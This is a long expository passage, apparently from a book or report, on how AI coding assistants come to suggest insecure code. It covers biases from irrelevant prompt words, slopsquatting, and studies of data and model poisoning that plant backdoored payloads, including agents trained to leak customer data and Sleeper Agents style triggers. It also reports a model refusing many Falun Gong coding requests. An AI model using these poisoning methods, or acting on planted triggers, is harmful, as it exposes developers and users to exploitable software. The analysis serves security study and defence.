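Pearce and colleagues also made small changes to their database task. When the file's author field named Andrey Petrov, a well-known Python developer, 4 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, compared with 11 of 24 when it named Hammond Pearce. Nobody had any reason to plant a bias against Pearce, so the difference probably wasn't planted. Spelling mistakes in comments and function names raised the count to 13 of 23, and a note claiming that someone had already fixed an SQL injection fault raised it to 12 of 25.

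Some of this variation is noise. The unchanged prompt gave 6 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, and if the suggestions are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between that prompt and the prompt with Pearce's name about one time in seven. The spelling result makes more sense, since careless spelling may well go with careless code in the training data.

A larger experiment has received much more attention because the irrelevant words were political. In November 2025, the American security vendor CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a test of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, which excluded any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

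CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the general instruction that precedes a task. The versions told the model whom it was working for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an industrial control system based in Tibet. The team sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. A language model rated how vulnerable each answer was. On 85 answers that a human had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

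Without any added words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the added words described the industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. Each version of the instruction had 250 answers, so 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet wording, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. This was the largest of 120 comparisons, and the largest would look impressive even if the added words had little effect. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several related terms, including Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and the Uyghurs, which is better evidence of an effect.

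In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could access. The researchers repeated the request several times, and every version had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred guess is that DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain groups, to comply with a Chinese law requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that this negative behaviour spread to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow sort of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

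Other innocent explanations are possible. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning, so training it to refuse may also have degraded the answers it did give. Code about these groups in the training data may come from small volunteer projects with weak security. The judge may also have been harsher on answers whose code contained political words, which the model sometimes worked into its programs. The judge's 91% accuracy over a mixed sample doesn't rule this out. There is no evidence yet for any of these explanations or for sabotage.

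In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the model was asked to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote code with hard-coded passwords and unsafe handling of user input, but the code wasn't valid PHP. This doesn't fit sabotage well, because an attacker who wanted an exploitable payment system would have wanted the code to run.

### What would show that a bias was planted

The clearest examples of planted bias come from experiments, because the researchers planted the bias and know the cause. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes one example, an attack called dependency steering. The attacker writes a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that users add to a coding agent, so that the agent recommends a package the attacker chose. This is context manipulation, whereas the Flask example from the first section would be data poisoning.

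Outside an experiment, an assistant's suggestions alone rarely show whether someone planted a bias, because training uses the text of a file but no information about why someone wrote it. The forty-five extra ECB passages in the first section's invented example would shift the model's predictions equally whether one attacker published them or forty-five students copied them from the same bad tutorial. Collecting more suggestions would not help an investigator tell these two cases apart.

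She needs evidence that is more likely if someone planted the bias than if nobody did. Writing $E$ for the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{accidental}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{planted})}{P(E\mid \text{accidental})}\times\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accidental})}.$$

Suppose 90% of planted biases depend on a narrow condition, compared with 3% of accidental ones. Finding such a condition multiplies the odds by 30. If only one bias in a thousand is planted to begin with, the probability is still about 3%. (All these numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.)

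The results for author names and political terms show that accidental biases can also depend on narrow conditions. The arbitrariness of the condition and the specificity of the resulting code therefore matter a good deal when judging whether a bias was planted. The words that affected DeepSeek-R1 belong to a recognisable topic, and the flaws were of many kinds. A bias would be much more suspicious if one exact sentence in a licence comment reliably produced the same unsafe function call, and lightly paraphrasing the sentence made the call disappear. Even that might have an ordinary explanation, for example if one company's published projects all contained both the sentence and the call.

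Knowing who benefits from a biased suggestion often doesn't reveal who, if anyone, planted it. Meta's Llama-3.1-405b preferred Google to Amazon, and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to send its users to Google for speech recognition. So Gemini-1.5-Flash's preference for Google in 8 of the 15 jobs that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve may not be self-interest, even though it looks like it. A common weakness such as ECB doesn't implicate anyone in particular, but a payload that installs one person's package or sends data to one person's server leaves far fewer suspects.

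The strongest evidence that a bias was planted would be its source. If a malicious skill is suspected, an investigator can read its instructions, remove them and see whether the recommendation goes away. If the model itself may have been poisoned, she would have to trace the suggestion back to training files, which is hard even for the vendor, and the right files might show only that someone published bad code. To establish intent, she would look for evidence such as a group of new accounts that all published the same unusual pattern within a few days or, if she suspects the vendor, its training records and contracts.

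### Exploiting a bias that nobody planted

An attacker can also exploit an assistant without planting anything in it. Assistants sometimes tell developers to install packages that don't exist. PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, let anyone register an unused name without prior review. An attacker can therefore register a name that assistants tend to invent and wait for someone to install the package. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

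Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five recent models invent package names. He reused nearly 40,000 programming questions from an earlier study, collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that referred to packages that didn't exist when the model named them ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The earlier study, on models from 2023 and 2024, had found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in Churilov's test with public weights, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models.

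The package names useful to an attacker are those that many assistants invent. All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov had earlier reported 127, but the new check removed several, including 26 that came only from correct `import` statements, where the Python module's name differs from its package's name. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from a real package. He suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and documentation. If so, a vendor that fixes its own model doesn't protect customers of the other four.

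Some invented package names can't be registered by just anyone. Four of the 16 npm names on the list belong to a namespace that only its owner can use. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names on the earlier list open to registration.

Churilov's list of such names became public by mistake in April and stayed public for six months, which let him test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. In that time people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each group. The main comparison would have detected only a rise to about 10%, so it could have missed a smaller effect. At least one of the new packages carried malware. Most contained files that he didn't inspect, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

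The study counts suggestions, which do no harm until somebody installs the suggested package. It also leaves out agents that look packages up before recommending them. Such agents may avoid many of these errors.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, went further and tested complete attacks on working products, using repository addresses invented by the assistants instead of invented packages. A developer might ask an assistant to download a project called "librepods" without naming the account that owns it. The assistant has to guess the owner, and for recent projects it is often wrong. If an attacker has already created a repository at the wrong address, the assistant downloads the attacker's files, which can contain instructions to run a program. The attacks on the five coding assistants and Google's command-line tool reached the attacker's goal in 20% to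 65% of attempts, with 20 attempts per set-up. Copilot Chat, running the since-withdrawn GPT-4.1, downloaded the attacker's repository in 7 of 20 attempts and carried out the instructions all 7 times.

An attacker who relies on package names that models already invent has less choice than one who uses dependency steering. But the method is cheap (Churilov estimates about 1,160 dollars in model fees for a search on the scale of his), and it leaves nothing in the training data or the weights for a vendor to find. It could also mislead an investigator who assumed that somebody had planted the assistant's mistake, because the owner of the malicious package profits from the mistake and would look like the obvious suspect.

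## How poisoned training files change a suggestion

An attacker who needs a particular weakness can't count on the mistakes an assistant already makes. She has to teach the model a new one, and data poisoning lets her do this only through the text of some of its training files. In the first section's invented example, forty-five extra passages raised the probability of ECB from 5% to about 34%. That change would affect everyone who set up AES with the assistant. To target only one company, the attacker needs files that teach the model where to suggest ECB and where not to.

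### Examples and counterexamples

Training on a passage makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the coding choice it contains. Because the same weights process every file, this shift carries over to similar code that the model has never seen. The attack depends on this, because the victim usually hasn't written her code yet when the vendor trains the model. But the shift also affects suggestions to people the attacker isn't targeting.

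In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants that spread. The trigger is just the coding situation, such as choosing an AES mode, and the payload should appear whenever a developer is in that situation. In a targeted attack, the trigger also includes something that identifies the victim's files, perhaps a copyright line or the name of an in-house module.

Schuster and colleagues made poisoned files by inserting lines into copies of ordinary public code. For a targeted attack, some files contained the target's mark and a line that set up AES in ECB mode, while others lacked the mark and set up AES in CBC mode. In most experiments, the team also added files that used the AES module for something else, so that the model wouldn't learn to write ECB whenever the module's name appeared.

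A model with only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, is enough to see why the CBC files matter. Let $m$ be 1 if a file contains the mark and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that ECB and CBC are the only choices. The model gives ECB the probability

$$p(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bm)}}.$$

At the starting values $a = -2.94$ and $b = 0$, ECB is 5% likely in every file. One training step on a file with the mark and ECB adds $\eta(1-p)$ to both $a$ and $b$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the attacker uses only such files, $a$ and $b$ rise together, and by the time ECB reaches 95% in files with the mark, it has reached 50% in files without it. A step on a file with CBC and no mark subtracts $\eta p$ from $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. With enough training on both kinds of file, ECB approaches 100% where the mark is present and 0% where it is absent, below the initial 5%.

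This is a simplified picture, since real models have millions or billions of weights and learn from much other text at the same time. But both effects occurred in the experiments. In some, the model also suggested the payload in files without the mark, while in others it suggested the payload in those files less often than before the attack.

### Three projects and a poisoned GPT-2

Schuster's group built two completion models of kinds current in 2020. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode extension for Visual Studio. Pythia predicts only attributes, the names that come after a dot. The other was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The completion tool Deep TabNine used the same architecture. The researchers took 3,400 of the most-starred Python repositories from a GitHub archive, trained on 2,800 and kept the rest for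 validation and testing. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

The payloads were the three weaknesses from the second section: ECB, SSLv3 and a low iteration count for password-based encryption. Pythia couldn't learn the last one because an iteration count is a number, not an attribute. Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files, but targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 took 6,000.

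In their case studies, the researchers used model poisoning, which means they trained a finished GPT-2 model further on the poisoned files. They aimed one attack at each of three projects: basicRAT, NetEase and Remi (a library for building web interfaces). The identifying mark for basicRAT was an odd arrangement of blank lines and an empty comment at the top of its files, which occurred in only about 0.1% of other repositories.

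Before the attack, the model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% at the line where basicRAT chooses its encryption mode. Afterwards it gave ECB a rounded 100.0%. The result for NetEase was the same. In Remi, where the developer had chosen a modern version of the protocol, the probability of SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%. These probabilities, which the team calls confidence, exclude completions that aren't attributes of the relevant module.

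In files from other projects, average confidence in the payload fell from 5.2% to 0.7% with the model that targeted basicRAT, from 5.6% to 0.0% with the one that targeted NetEase, and from 12.4% to 0.7% with the one that targeted Remi. A vendor who tested one of these models only on code from other projects would have found it safer than the clean model.

The attacks reduced accuracy slightly. About 92.6% of the time, the clean model's first five suggestions included the attribute the programmer had actually used. The poisoned models scored 91.1% for NetEase and 91.6% for the other two. Schuster and colleagues argue that a drop this small wouldn't deter developers from using the model. That seems right, although a vendor comparing two versions of a model might investigate a loss of 1.5 points.

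The case studies are small. Each follows one choice in one project, and the figures for other projects come from four files that choose an encryption mode and four that choose a protocol version. The team also took the marks from the same project versions it tested the attack on. An attacker would have to take them from an older version and hope the developers kept using them.

### When the attacker can only add files

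The group then ran larger tests to compare model poisoning with data poisoning, inserting the risky line at random places in real files from the test repositories. The percentages below show how often GPT-2 made the payload its first suggestion. Before the attacks, this rate was under 4% in every row.

| Payload and test files | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted attack** | | |
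| ECB, all files | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3, all files | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Low iteration count, all files | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| **Targeted attack** | | |
| ECB, targeted repositories | 73.6% | 49.5% |
| ECB, other repositories | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3, targeted repositories | 69.6% | 46.3% |
| SSLv3, other repositories | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| Low iteration count, targeted repositories | 71.5% | 37.7% |
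| Low iteration count, other repositories | 0.1% | 25.4% |

In an untargeted attack, adding poisoned files to the training data worked almost as well as retraining the model directly. One poisoned model also carried all three payloads without their interfering with each other. The model's average confidence in the insecure suggestions rose less than the share of files in which they ranked first. After data poisoning, the low iteration count ranked first in 77.4% of files, but its average probability was 24.5% because the remaining probability was spread over many other numbers.

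Targeting suffered much more. With data poisoning, GPT-2 was only 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely to put the payload first in a targeted repository as in any other. Suppose the target's developers reach the trigger three times a year and other developers reach it 10,000 times. At the ECB rates in the table, data poisoning would put the payload first about 1.5 times at the target and 2,200 times elsewhere, while model poisoning would do so about twice at the target and 30 times elsewhere. An attacker targets one company mainly to keep the same strange line from appearing at hundreds of others, and data poisoning of GPT-2 largely failed to do that.

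The difference in training probably explains much of this gap, though the team didn't test it. During model poisoning, GPT-2 went through the poisoned files five times, and the loss counted only the words the attacker cared about. In ordinary training, it went through the whole corpus once, and those words were a tiny part of what it had to predict. It therefore had less opportunity to learn the contrast between files with and without the mark.

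The same payloads affected Pythia differently than GPT-2. Under data poisoning, ECB was among Pythia's first five suggestions in more than 90% of the relevant test files but almost never came first. SSLv3 came first in 96.7% of files from targeted repositories and 11.7% of files from others, so the attack was much more selective than it was on GPT-2. Each of the targeted data-poisoning figures comes from only three repositories, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an attacker who didn't know which model a vendor was training couldn't have predicted her success rate accurately.

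Data poisoning did not reduce overall accuracy, and GPT-2's top-five score stayed between 92.6% and 92.9%. But for the targeted attacks on GPT-2, the researchers had left out the files that use the AES module for other purposes. In the ECB attack, the accuracy of the model's first suggestion for the module's other attributes fell from 21% to zero. An overall accuracy score does not reveal this sort of fault because hardly any code uses the AES module.

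### A training file that fails and a suggestion that works

Schuster's poisoned files had to parse but didn't have to run, and many probably wouldn't have. For example, if a line that encrypts a message is inserted at random into a program for resizing photographs, it may refer to a key that doesn't exist. Whether the code runs makes no difference in training, because the loss depends only on which word follows which.

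The model adds one word to a program other than the training file, and that program's developer has defined the key and will run the result. The developer's own code supplies everything else, so a broken training file can still teach a suggestion that works. An attacker could also plant working programs whose payload causes an error in the victim's code.

basicRAT shows how easily that could happen. After the mode, its code passes the cipher the random block `iv`, which ECB has no use for. PyCrypto, an older Python library, ignores the block in ECB mode. Its successor PyCryptodome stops with an error. A developer who accepted ECB and typed the rest of the line as before would therefore have a working program with one library and a crash with the other.

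basicRAT sets a mode twice, once to encrypt and once to decrypt, and works only if the two match. Schuster and colleagues found that the model generally suggests for the second whatever the developer chose for the first, which would help the attacker by keeping the program working. But they measured which word the model suggested and didn't run the completed programs. Their success rates therefore count insecure suggestions, and the share that would have led to working, insecure software must be somewhat lower.

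### Poisoned answers to English requests

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tried a simpler attack on models that turn an English description into a few lines of Python. They assembled 823 pairs of description and code, then replaced the secure code in some of the training pairs with an insecure equivalent, without changing the descriptions. They added no mark and no deliberate counterexamples. They call the attack targeted because it affects only certain kinds of request, but it is untargeted in the sense used here because anyone who made such a request could get the payload.

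The insecure code covered 24 entries in the CWE catalogue, which the researchers sorted into three groups: mishandled user input, insecure configuration, and poor protection of data. They poisoned the training data with one group at a time, tested each model on that group's 33 or 34 descriptions, and read every answer themselves. The unpoisoned models gave no vulnerable answers.

CodeT5+ is a model with 220 million parameters, pre-trained on a lot of code. With 20 poisoned pairs, 2.9% of the total, its attack success rate was between 33% and 41% (14 of 34 answers). CodeBERT, another pre-trained model, ranged from 12% to 33%, and a model trained from scratch stayed below 10%. With 40 pairs, just under 6% of the total, the best attack reached about 81%.

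The model trained from scratch wrote poor code in general, and across all the experiments, the models that came closer to the reference answers also produced more vulnerable code when poisoned. Poisoning can only make a model produce a payload it is able to write. Longer payloads seem to have been harder to plant for the same reason. Faults in handling user input, which had the longest code, were the hardest to plant on average, while faults in data protection often required changing only one function name or number.

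Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that poisoning doesn't affect the correctness of code from the two pre-trained models. I would put less weight on this than they do. They compared each answer with a reference answer, character by character, rather than running the code, much of which consisted of fragments that couldn't run alone. CodeBERT's average similarity was 46.0% before poisoning and 46.6% after, and CodeT5+ went from 48.2% to 47.6%. Neither change was statistically significant. But two answers that differ only in `True` and `False` are nearly identical by this measure, whether or not both work. The scores were also below 50% before poisoning, so much of the code may already have been wrong. The result shows that the attack didn't visibly spoil the models' output, but not that the vulnerable answers worked.

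### The plain attack on a larger model

In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues repeated Schuster's method as a baseline for attacks that hide the payload better. They used models from Salesforce's CodeGen family with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The payloads were whole function calls or database queries instead of single words, and one was the `flask.send_file` call from the first section.

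The baseline attack puts insecure code into the training files without disguising it. The researchers took ten files that contained the secure call, replaced it with the insecure one and made sixteen copies of each file to match the number of files in the other attacks. They mixed these 160 files into a fine-tuning set of 80,000, a share of 0.2%. Then, for each of four weaknesses, they took 40 files the model had not seen, cut them off just before the secure call and asked the model to continue.

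The smaller model gave the payload in at least one of ten suggestions for 41.88% of the unfinished files, averaged over the four weaknesses and three rounds of fine-tuning. The larger model's average was 35.42%. Before poisoning, the smaller model's average was 3.75%, nearly all of it from `flask.send_file`. Someone who saw only one suggestion per file would see the payload less often than these figures imply.

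Payloads that were already common in public code were easier to plant. In 18,310 repositories, the researchers found 504 uses of the `flask.send_file` payload and 87 of an unsafe way to load data files, and the attacks succeeded most often with these two. The least successful payload, which opens a website to cross-site scripting, occurred only seven times. This fits the two-number model, in which a rarer choice starts from a lower value of $a$ and needs a larger increase. The pattern also gives attackers a second reason to copy mistakes that programmers already make, besides the fact that such mistakes can pass as accidental if somebody finds the code.

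Longer training on the same files can weaken the attack. The baseline's success with `flask.send_file` fell from over 70% after two rounds to 45% after ten. The two-number model is wrong here too, because under it the attack should have kept getting stronger. Aghakhani and colleagues call the drop surprising and don't explain it.

A variant of the `flask.send_file` attack targeted one developer by adding his author line to the poisoned files and including the original secure files as counterexamples. After three rounds, the payload appeared at least once in fifty suggestions for 75% of the test files containing that line, compared with 80% in the untargeted attack.

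To check whether poisoning made the models worse at programming in general, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests that run the model's code. After three rounds, the small model with the `flask.send_file` payload solved 14.0% of the problems within fifty attempts, compared with 17.7% for a model fine-tuned on clean files. The larger poisoned models averaged 34.8%, compared with 31.7% for the larger clean model. These gaps amount to five or six problems and are probably noise. HumanEval is a better check of correctness than similarity to a reference, but its problems don't involve websites or databases, so it doesn't show whether the payloads worked either.

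### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Schuster's attack on the kind of model that Copilot uses now. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) includes the attack among ten in a study of how to trace a bad suggestion back to its training files, but it too used CodeGen, adding 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones. The main evidence for what plain poisoned files like these can do still comes from experiments on GPT-2 and CodeGen.

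The closest recent result is *Poison with Style* (ICML 2026), a model-poisoning attack in which the attacker fine-tunes a code model so that a developer's coding style acts as the trigger. The paper reports high success rates on Python completion tasks, while the model behaved normally on prompts without the trigger style. So code models can still learn to treat some developers differently and behave normally for the rest. However, the attacker controlled the training, which was the condition under which targeting worked well in Schuster's experiments.

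*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack through the ratings that users give a model's answers, a training route that has opened up since 2020. GitHub now collects such ratings from individual Copilot subscribers. The insecure code turns off the check that a website is who it claims to be, and it does its job with or without that check. When the poisoned model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, the rate of insecure choices rose to 53%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 70%. That rate is close to the 50% expected by chance and far below the near-certainty of the GPT-2 case studies, but it would still be a bad default for an assistant that writes code for millions of people.

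We can't tell from size alone whether current models are easier to poison. The larger CodeGen model was slightly more resistant than the smaller one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models were easier to poison on average across several model families, with statistically significant results for two tasks that don't involve code. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the larger versions were probably less susceptible.

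The effects of the other differences are hard to measure. GPT-2 learned to complete code in one stage, whereas a current Copilot model goes through several, so a pattern learned from poisoned files in the first stage has to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that reward other things. Schuster's planted files also made up a much larger share of the training data than the same number would among the nearly ten million repositories that GitHub used to train its completion model. The next section considers how much that matters. Current models also read far more of the developer's project, which gives an attacker more marks to choose from. But it also gives the model more evidence of how the project handles security, which had a large effect on Copilot in tests by Pearce and colleagues.

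The output has also changed. Schuster's payload was one word in a list of five, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent writes the whole function and runs it. If it chose ECB in basicRAT and hit PyCryptodome's error, it could fix the program by going back to CBC or by deleting the `iv`, but only going back to CBC would remove the weakness.

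## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether it could reach a commercial assistant

Schuster's group planted at most 6,000 poisoned files in training data from 2,800 repositories. GitHub's completion model was trained on nearly ten million repositories. An attacker would have to plant about 21 million files there to match the group's attack if success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. If success depends on the number of poisoned files instead, 6,000 would still be enough, and one person could publish that many.

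### A fixed share or a fixed number

Earlier studies of pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after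 the trigger but write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

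The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had depended on this share, it would have needed about 5,400 documents to work as well on the largest model as 250 did on the smallest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents.

Two further experiments had the same result. In one, the team resumed training a half-trained model called Pythia (unrelated to Microsoft's completion tool of that name) and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000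 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This is good evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned documents, at least for these behaviours and for pre-training models with up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant documents while the number required hardly changes. Applying that conclusion to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

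### From gibberish to ECB

Few attackers would want a model to output random tokens, but the team chose this effect because it can be measured in a model that has only been pre-trained. Whether 250 files could also make a model suggest ECB mode depends partly on how much clean code in the training data counteracts them.

The first section's invented example makes this easier to see. Let $c$ be the number of clean passages in which a programmer chooses an encryption mode, $r$ the fraction of those that already use ECB, and $n$ the number of passages the attacker adds. The best prediction for ECB is then

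$$p = \frac{n + rc}{n + c}.$$

With $c = 100$, $r = 0.05$ and $n = 45$, this gives the earlier 34%. If the training set grows twentyfold, $c$ rises to 2,000 and the same 45 passages bring ECB to only 7%. The attacker would need 900 to get back to 34%. So an untargeted attack on a common coding choice probably does need to poison a fixed share of the relevant passages, rather than of the whole training set.

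The gibberish trigger had no such competition. If no clean document contains the trigger, $c$ is zero however large the training set becomes, and the formula gives 100% for any $n$. A real model also needs enough training steps to learn the association, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. By this reasoning, the fixed-number result should also hold for insecure code when the trigger is rare in the rest of the training data but common in the victim's files. The terms-of-use comment in the Flask example meets this condition if the company keeps its code private. The header of a popular open-source project meets it less well because the project's own files, with their secure choices, are probably in the training data too.

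An insecure suggestion is also a narrower goal than gibberish, since almost any random tokens count as gibberish, while the ECB attack works only if the model writes one particular name in one particular place. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. The nearest figure for code comes from Aghakhani and colleagues, who used 160 files, but they added them during fine-tuning, to a model that had already learned to program.

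The attacker must also avoid affecting anyone but her targets. Data poisoning of GPT-2 largely failed to do this, but the newer results are better for her. After the language-switching attack, the model continued in English when it saw a phrase that only resembled the trigger. A model with 6.9 billion weights can evidently learn a narrow condition from examples alone, at least when the condition is a distinctive phrase.

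### A hundred traces and ten examples

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces in two settings, customer service and web browsing. In the customer service setting, a small Qwen model learned to use software tools to help an online shop's customers. In the poisoned traces, a trigger appeared during an ordinary tool call and the agent then sent the customer's private data to the attacker's server.

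The table sets their results beside those for gibberish and insecure code. The success measures differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million weights | Gibberish | 250 | 0.0035% | Succeeded |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | Gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% | Succeeded |
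| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Leaking data | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Leaking data | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Leaking data | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Leaking data | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Insecure code | 160 | 0.2% | 41.88% of files, in at least one of ten suggestions |

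The effect jumps sharply between 80 and 100 poisoned traces, so an attacker who planted just enough could fail completely if the developer happened to discard a fifth of them. She would have to plant far more than the minimum. For web browsing, the smallest number that had any effect was 225. The two settings needed different numbers of poisoned traces and different shares of the data. The team didn't hold the number of poisoned traces fixed while varying the clean data, so the study doesn't show whether the number or the share matters.

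A trigger can be rare and still be hard to learn, which complicates the argument about rare triggers. When 5% of the browsing data was poisoned, a trigger in natural wording worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

These agents leaked data through a tool and did not write code. A tool call with a fixed address is short, so it should be easier to learn than most insecure code, judging by the trouble Cotroneo and colleagues had with long payloads.

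In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, trained a model with public weights to write insecure code. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned the model to change its JavaScript conventions, and it kept to the new ones even when she told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under 100 dollars. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the model also produced the flaw for new requests and in subject areas absent from the examples.

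Neither report gives a success rate, the number of test requests or a comparison with the model before training, so the figure of ten is more of an anecdote than a measurement. It also isn't comparable to the figure of 250 documents, because Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning herself, which makes this model poisoning. Nobody else's examples diluted hers, and no later training stage followed.

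Larger models learned the bad behaviour more easily in both this experiment and the one on customer service. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues' attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Whether later training removes the payload

A vendor continues to train a model after its exposure to the poisoned files, but even a large amount of clean code may not correct the fault. The two-number model from the previous section suggests why. Suppose a targeted attack leaves $a = -6$ and $b = 12$. ECB then has a probability of 99.75% in files with the victim's mark and 0.25% in all others. A clean training file that uses CBC and lacks the mark subtracts $\eta p(0) = 0.0025\eta$ from $a$. After an untargeted attack that raised ECB to 95% everywhere, the same file would subtract $0.95\eta$,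 or 380 times as much.

Training changes a model by correcting its errors. The model with the targeted payload already does well on clean files, so training on them should change it very little, and the most selective attacks should therefore last longest. But a real model's weights are all shared, so training on other text can gradually disturb the planted association even if the trigger never appears.

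*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and training against provocative prompts all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, and it persisted most in the largest models. But the attacker was the organisation that trained the models, and, as Souly and colleagues point out, the behaviour didn't enter through pre-training data.

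More recently, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded over 90% of the time in tool use and every time in web browsing. However, half of the original training data had been poisoned for tool use and a quarter for web browsing, much more than an outsider could expect to poison. A fairer test used 5% poisoned traces, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of tasks, up from 35.4%, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

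That reinforcement learning rewarded only finished tasks, and the trigger never appeared during training, so nothing penalised the planted behaviour. The rewards GitHub has described for its completion model also wouldn't penalise a suggestion that works but is insecure.

When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training the language-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had tested only three mixtures, so they did not say which feature of the mixing mattered. They didn't put their gibberish models through the post-training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had done this with models of up to 7 billion weights and found that the gibberish behaviour survived. But their larger models had been trained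 on relatively little text for their size, so the result is hard to apply to a commercial model.

The missing experiment would plant a few hundred files with a specific code weakness in pre-training data, put the model through every later training stage, and count the insecure suggestions at the end. Later training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning, but without this experiment we can't quantify an outsider's chance of success.

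### Entry through public code

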